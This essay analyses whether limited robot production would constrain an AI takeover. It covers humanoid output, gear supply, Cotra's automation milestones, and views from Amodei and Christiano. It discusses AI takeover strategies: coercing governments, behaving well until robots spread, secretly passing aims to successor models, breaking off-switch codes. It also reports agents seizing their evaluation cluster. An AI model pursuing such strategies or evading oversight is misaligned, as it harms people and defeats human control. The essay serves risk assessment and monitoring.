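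How fast robots could replace people depends partly on whether factories and parts can keep up. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. With unlimited money, a robot factory in China could probably be built in six to nine months. Western countries usually need two years or more to build a factory, but converting a car plant is quicker. Ford spent eight to ten months switching a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

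Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. These numbers are small for the world economy, but they don't include the people who make the parts.

Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. Companies make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. The scarce part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. In the design that Denain and Rivière use, each robot needs six planetary reducers. Manufacturers make about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. The supply of another type of reducer limits production to the same number.

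Suppliers can expand because making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip making. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold in a surge. More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

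They conclude that if the surge comes in 2027, production of 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 million to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would need unusual luck. These figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because much of 2028 would go into building factories. The figures also depend on robots becoming useful for most manual work by the end of 2027, which is much less certain than the supply of gears.

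### Doubling from 50,000 robots

Much depends on how fast production grows. If it started at 20,000 robots a year and doubled every year, it would pass 10 million a year after nine years (20,000 × 2⁹ = 10.24 million).

Humanoid makers already ship well over 20,000 robots a year. According to IT之家, Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. If shipments doubled every year from 50,000, they would pass 10 million after eight doublings, in 2034, only one year sooner than if they started from 20,000.

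Disagreements about the present count therefore matter little here. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that China alone shipped over 30,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 worldwide. At yearly doubling, the lower figure would reach the higher one in less than six months.

Doubling every six months makes a much bigger difference, because production then quadruples each year.

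| Year | Made that year, doubling yearly | Total made since the start of 2026 | Made that year, doubling every six months | Total made since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2028 | 200,000 | 350,000 | 800,000 | 1.05 million |
| 2030 | 800,000 | 1.55 million | 12.8 million | 17.05 million |
| 2032 | 3.2 million | 6.35 million | 205 million | 273 million |
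| 2034 | 12.8 million | 25.55 million | 3.3 billion | 4.4 billion |

If production doubles every six months, it passes 10 million humanoids a year in 2030 instead of 2034. That is above the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible, and the figures for later years are absurd, with the world making more than twice as many humanoids as cars by 2032. Production might keep doubling that fast for a few years, but limits on factories and parts would slow it well before 2032.

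Commercial forecasts are closer to yearly doubling. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts more than 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, somewhat below the 800,000 in the table. Omdia expects yearly shipments of advanced robots to pass a million by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). All of these figures are far below the scenario in *AI 2027*, where factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

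Even yearly doubling would eventually produce enough robots to replace many people. A robot that ran continuously all year would work more than four times as many hours as a full-time worker, so about 5 million equally skilled robots could do the work of 20 million people. The total in the table passes 5 million in 2032. That is much sooner than Lee's median of fifty years, so his forecast depends more on skill, repair and the location of the work than on how many robots companies can make.

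The totals assume that no robot wears out. If each one lasted only a year, about 12.8 million would be working at the end of 2034 instead of 25.55 million. Half would still be working because production has grown so fast that half of all the robots are less than a year old. If production doubled every six months, three-quarters would be that new, and only a quarter would be lost.

The effect of short robot lifetimes is clearer when production stops growing. If factories kept making 12.8 million robots a year, robots that lasted ten years would build up to a fleet of 128 million, while robots that lasted one year would stay at 12.8 million. If each robot had to be scrapped after a week because nobody could replace a worn-out elbow motor, only about 246,000 would be working at a time.

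Wear matters even more once robots are building the robots. If 100 robots can build another 100 in a year and none wear out, there are 200 after one year and 400 after two. If each wears out after a year, the original 100 are gone by the time their replacements are ready, and the population never grows. Robots that wore out after a year but could copy themselves in six months would still multiply, but there would be 800 after two years instead of 1,600. For an AI trying to do without people, a robot that can replace another robot's elbow motor may therefore be more useful than a faster assembly line.

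## When lack of physical means becomes the limit

Whether a lack of robots would stop an AI depends on which of four aims it has: disrupting society, coercing a government, gaining lasting control, or doing without people altogether. An AI might not need any robots to black out a city, but to outlive people it would need robots that could repair one another.

A shortage is the binding constraint if removing it alone would change the outcome. Two hypothetical changes to the world of December 2026 can test this. In the first, AI becomes far better than any human expert at everything a computer can do, including steering robots, but the world has only the robots, drones, factories and laboratories it has now. In the second, AI stays as it is, but companies and armies own tens of millions of robots with hands as good as a person's, and all the drones they could want. In both cases, some AI systems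 are trying to achieve the aim, since otherwise neither change would matter.

| Aim | Far better software, same machines | Far better machines, same software | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting society | Probably succeeds, using equipment that is already connected | Adds some targets to hijack, but machines weren't the main shortage | Whether defenders with similar AI would fix the weak points first |
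| Coercing a government | Might succeed, if people can't remove the threat | Probably fails, because today's agents can't manage a long campaign | Whether the government would give in or shut down the servers |
| Gaining lasting control | Might succeed, as long as people keep working | Probably fails, for the same reason | Whether people would notice in time and refuse to cooperate |
| Doing without people | Fails at first, because too few machines can replace human work | Fails, because today's software couldn't run an economy of robots | How soon better software could provide the machines |

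### Why the answers differ

Disruption depends least on new machines because power grids and payment systems already run on computers that an intruder might reach. But defenders would have better AI too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that attack and defence may be more evenly matched in computer security than in biology.

Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* (2026) argues that an AI that didn't care about its own survival could release a biological weapon, perhaps through an automated laboratory or a person with access to one. The AI would soon stop running too, because it would need more machines to survive human extinction than to cause it.

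Coercion and lasting control depend heavily on what people do. More drones would make a threat more serious, but an AI would also have to keep the threat credible for months, watch for sabotage and respond to whatever the government tried. Agents that can finish a day's programming still struggle to manage a shop for months, so more machines probably wouldn't be enough for them to coerce a government or stay in control.

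Far better software might be enough for lasting control, but only while people kept running the power stations and chip factories. They might do so because the AI paid them well, frightened them or hid its role. If they stopped, the AI would need machines to force or replace them, and it would have too few. A lack of physical means could therefore suddenly become the limit.

An AI couldn't do without people in either case. If a bakery's oven and its bakers can each handle only 40 loaves an hour, adding a second oven alone won't produce more bread. Similarly, a lack of robots isn't strictly the limit yet, even for this aim. It would become the limit once software could run all the machines and there were too few of them.

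### Cotra's six milestones

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) offers a way to estimate when that might happen, which is to imagine removing all the people from one sector of the economy and ask how much its output would fall. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100%. Farmers have far better machines than they did a thousand years ago, but if nobody could do farm work, the combine harvesters would sit unused and everyone would starve.

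| Milestone | What would happen in the sector | When Cotra expects it in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, output would fall drastically but, for the first time, not to zero | By about 2028, and possibly already |
| Parity | Removing the AI would slow the work more than removing all the people | A couple of years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would increase output | Within a year of parity |

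The losses from removing people and from removing AI can add up to more than 100%, because each makes the other more productive. A sector that would lose 70% of its output without people and 80% without AI has passed parity, though people still do much useful work there. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person who teams up with a chess program adds to the cost and doesn't help it win.

Cotra applies these three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which makes six milestones. AI production means everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chips, chip factories and their equipment, and power plants.

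When she wrote the post in April 2026, Cotra thought that agents left to do AI research alone would probably get catastrophically stuck within weeks. But she wasn't sure, and she pointed out that adequacy will be hard to spot, because no company would hand over its research as soon as AI might barely cope. She expects supremacy to follow parity quickly because, at parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

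The production milestones come later in her account. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the AIs produced by this research could probably learn new skills, including mining, chip making and operating robots, from far less data. Reaching adequacy in production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

Adequacy in AI production is roughly the same as self-sufficiency, which Cotra thinks will more likely than not arrive within ten years. If AI reaches supremacy in AI research around 2031 and becomes self-sufficient in 2036, software would be far ahead for about five years, and machines would be the limit. This estimate is rough because Cotra treats ten years as about an even bet, so the gap could be shorter or longer. If software moved as fast as Cotra expects but Lee's median of fifty years for self-sufficiency was right, the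 gap would last about 45 years.

The gap might also begin sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarises a discussion in which Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil, estimated the chance that AI will speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

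People would still be useful to an AI at the stage of bare adequacy in production. If it got rid of them then, it would survive but lose most of its ability to make chips and electricity. An AI that wanted to grow quickly would do better to keep them until parity, or even supremacy. Cotra thinks that by the time production reaches supremacy, machines will do all the fighting for every country, and AI systems that wanted a takeover could manage one very easily.

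### A country of geniuses with no bodies

Amodei describes what AI might be like during such a gap. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment, and it might design new ones. Millions of copies could run at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away.

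Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He regards the lack of a body as the best counterargument, but replies that the AIs could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, build their own robots, or manipulate or pay people. He also doubts that control requires a physical presence, since people already do many things on behalf of someone they have never met.

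These replies work much better for some aims than for others. An AI could stay in power by hiring people who never meet it, but to do without people, AIs would have to build robots. Amodei accepts that the physical world may respond too slowly for them to use their full speed. If builders took six months to finish a factory, an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of 50 years to plan the next one in detail, but it would still have to wait for the first to be finished.

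Amodei also expects many of the effects on society to come a few years after the technology. He doesn't think a takeover is inevitable, or that theory alone shows it to be probable. His replies are about whether AIs without bodies could take over if they tried.

### Waiting for people to build the robots

An AI that lacked machines might only have to wait for people to supply them. In the scenario that Astral Codex Ten considers hardest to dismiss, the AI behaves well, companies sell it widely, and people install it in factories and armies because it is cheaper or more effective than human workers and soldiers. In the 2030s, or later if progress is slow, robots outnumber people. The AI could then kill everyone in several ways, and its data centres would keep running because robots would already be doing the mining, driving and repairs.

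If this argument is right, a lack of robots would only delay a takeover, as it does for Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. The AI wouldn't have to hide a factory or recruit anyone, because people would build the robots for their own reasons.

But waiting is risky for the AI. Companies replace their leading models often, so a model that was plotting in 2026 would probably be out of use long before there were enough robots. It would have to pass its aims on to its successors without anyone noticing, as Agent-4 does in the same story. It would also have to care about the distant future. A model that mainly wanted a high score on its current task would have no reason to behave well for ten years in the hope of eventually controlling a robot army.

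That is a serious problem for a story about one AI that plots patiently, but the danger doesn't depend on such a plot. If people automate their armies and factories, an AI that first turned against them in 2040 would already have machines to use, even if no earlier model had planned anything. Amodei also points out that companies train their models in similar ways, so those models may go wrong in similar ways. Successive models might then share a dangerous tendency without one passing it to the next.

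People could refuse to automate their armies, or they could fit every robot with an off switch. Astral Codex Ten replies that a superintelligent AI might break the codes protecting the switches, and that human control would have to succeed every time while an AI would need to win only once. The second argument is more convincing if one success would be permanent, and less so for failed attempts, because people who survived one could find out how it happened and change their defences.

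### Using the gap to notice and respond

While AI still needs people to keep it running, people can refuse to do that work. Governments could spend those years testing models, limiting what AI controls and keeping human staff in vital jobs. multipliercg raises the question of whether rules or supply problems could keep part of the chip industry from being automated even after the technology was ready. Governments might deliberately prolong AI's dependence on people by, for example, requiring human technicians in chip factories, though this would raise costs and work poorly if other countries had no such law.

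This plan could fail if people lost control at the start of the gap. In lectures given in November 2026, Christiano said the risk of a takeover within the next three years was high (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He defines a takeover as AI systems making the decisions, with a person who tried to stop them being as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. By that definition, the AIs could still depend on human workers. His three-year forecast is therefore compatible with Cotra's ten-year one, because they are about different outcomes.

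Since 2023, Christiano has moved away from expecting AI to be running the factories before anything terrible happens. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. Christiano thought there was roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down, and he put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He counts drones and robots as only some of the advantages an AI might have, alongside hacking, persuasion and new weapons.

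Part of Christiano's evidence is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the group of computers running their evaluation. He considers this close to the early course of a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't aiming for a complete takeover. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi (2026) suspects that many people doubt such an incident could grow into something humanity couldn't recover from. Zvi thinks it could, but lists several ways it might end better. For example, the AI might stop once it got its high score, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it.

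Noticing would help only if somebody then acted. Christiano worries that if a company paused to make its model safer, someone might steal the model, and the company would then face a rival with the same dangerous system and less reason to be careful. Amodei thinks stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is unrealistic, but he believes democracies could gain a few years by keeping advanced chips from authoritarian rivals. If Cotra is right, those few years might be most of the gap.

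A lack of robots gives people leverage, but mainly against an AI that wants to replace them. People might stay alive and employed because the AI lacks robots, but still lose control to it.

### Whether better AI would close the gap

Better AI might also make the gap very short. If Cotra is right that today's robots are limited more by poor control than by poor bodies, an AI that could learn a new physical skill from a few examples would make existing robots far more useful almost at once. Companies would then have good reason to build many more, and the AI could help design the robots and the factories. Cotra thinks biological machines might come before good robots, but people or robots would still have to do the laboratory work first.

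Good control can't make up for missing hardware. According to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, some robot hands have as many as 27 independent movements, slightly more than a human hand, and some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single fingertip. But none of those sensors can withstand heavy use, and no robot hand comes close to combining a human hand's flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

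There are also too few robots. Even if the roughly 50,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 had perfect hands and worked without breaks, they could do the work of only about 200,000 people, and AI probably depends on far more people than that. Specialised robots would help, but most are fixed in place in factories that make other products.

Better AI would therefore shorten the part of the gap caused by poor control much more than the part caused by having to build things. It might cut the gap from decades to years, but cutting it to weeks would probably require the biological route, and nobody knows whether that would work.

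### Signs that the limit is easing

Most of the measures worth tracking concern an AI's ability to manage without people. An AI could disrupt a country, or perhaps coerce its government, before any of these measures changed much.

- Robot hands that keep a good sense of touch through months of factory work would show that robots were getting the hardware they need for repairs. Cotra and Lee discussed hands at length, and Cotra would like to see their improvement plotted on a graph.
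- Robots that did unfamiliar jobs at human speed, with nobody steering, would show that control was improving. Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to control robots in simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed, according to Patel. Success at laundry would still be weak evidence about stuck bolts. Promotional videos are weaker still, because, as Second Thoughts warns, a company may be showing the one attempt in 100 that worked.
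- More humanoids in ordinary factory jobs, bought without subsidies, would suggest that general-purpose robots were starting to replace the people who work around specialised machines. Sales to theme parks wouldn't count.
- Longer periods between breakdowns would mean that a fleet of robots could grow instead of wearing out. It would matter even more if robots did the repairs.
- A large rise in the supply of precision gears, the part that Denain and Rivière found scarcest, would mean that robot production could jump. Gear makers have to expand before robot makers can, so this might be one of the earliest signs.
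- The length of time a power station or chip factory could run with nobody on site would be the most direct measure of progress towards adequacy in AI production. It would count specialised robots as well as humanoids. An increase from hours to months would be alarming even if the robots looked nothing like people.
- A fall in the number of people AI depends on, from tens of millions to 100,000 or fewer, would show that refusing to work was becoming a weaker defence.
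- A fall in the number of soldiers needed to supply, charge and launch each drone would make coercion easier, because fewer people would be in a position to stop a second attack.
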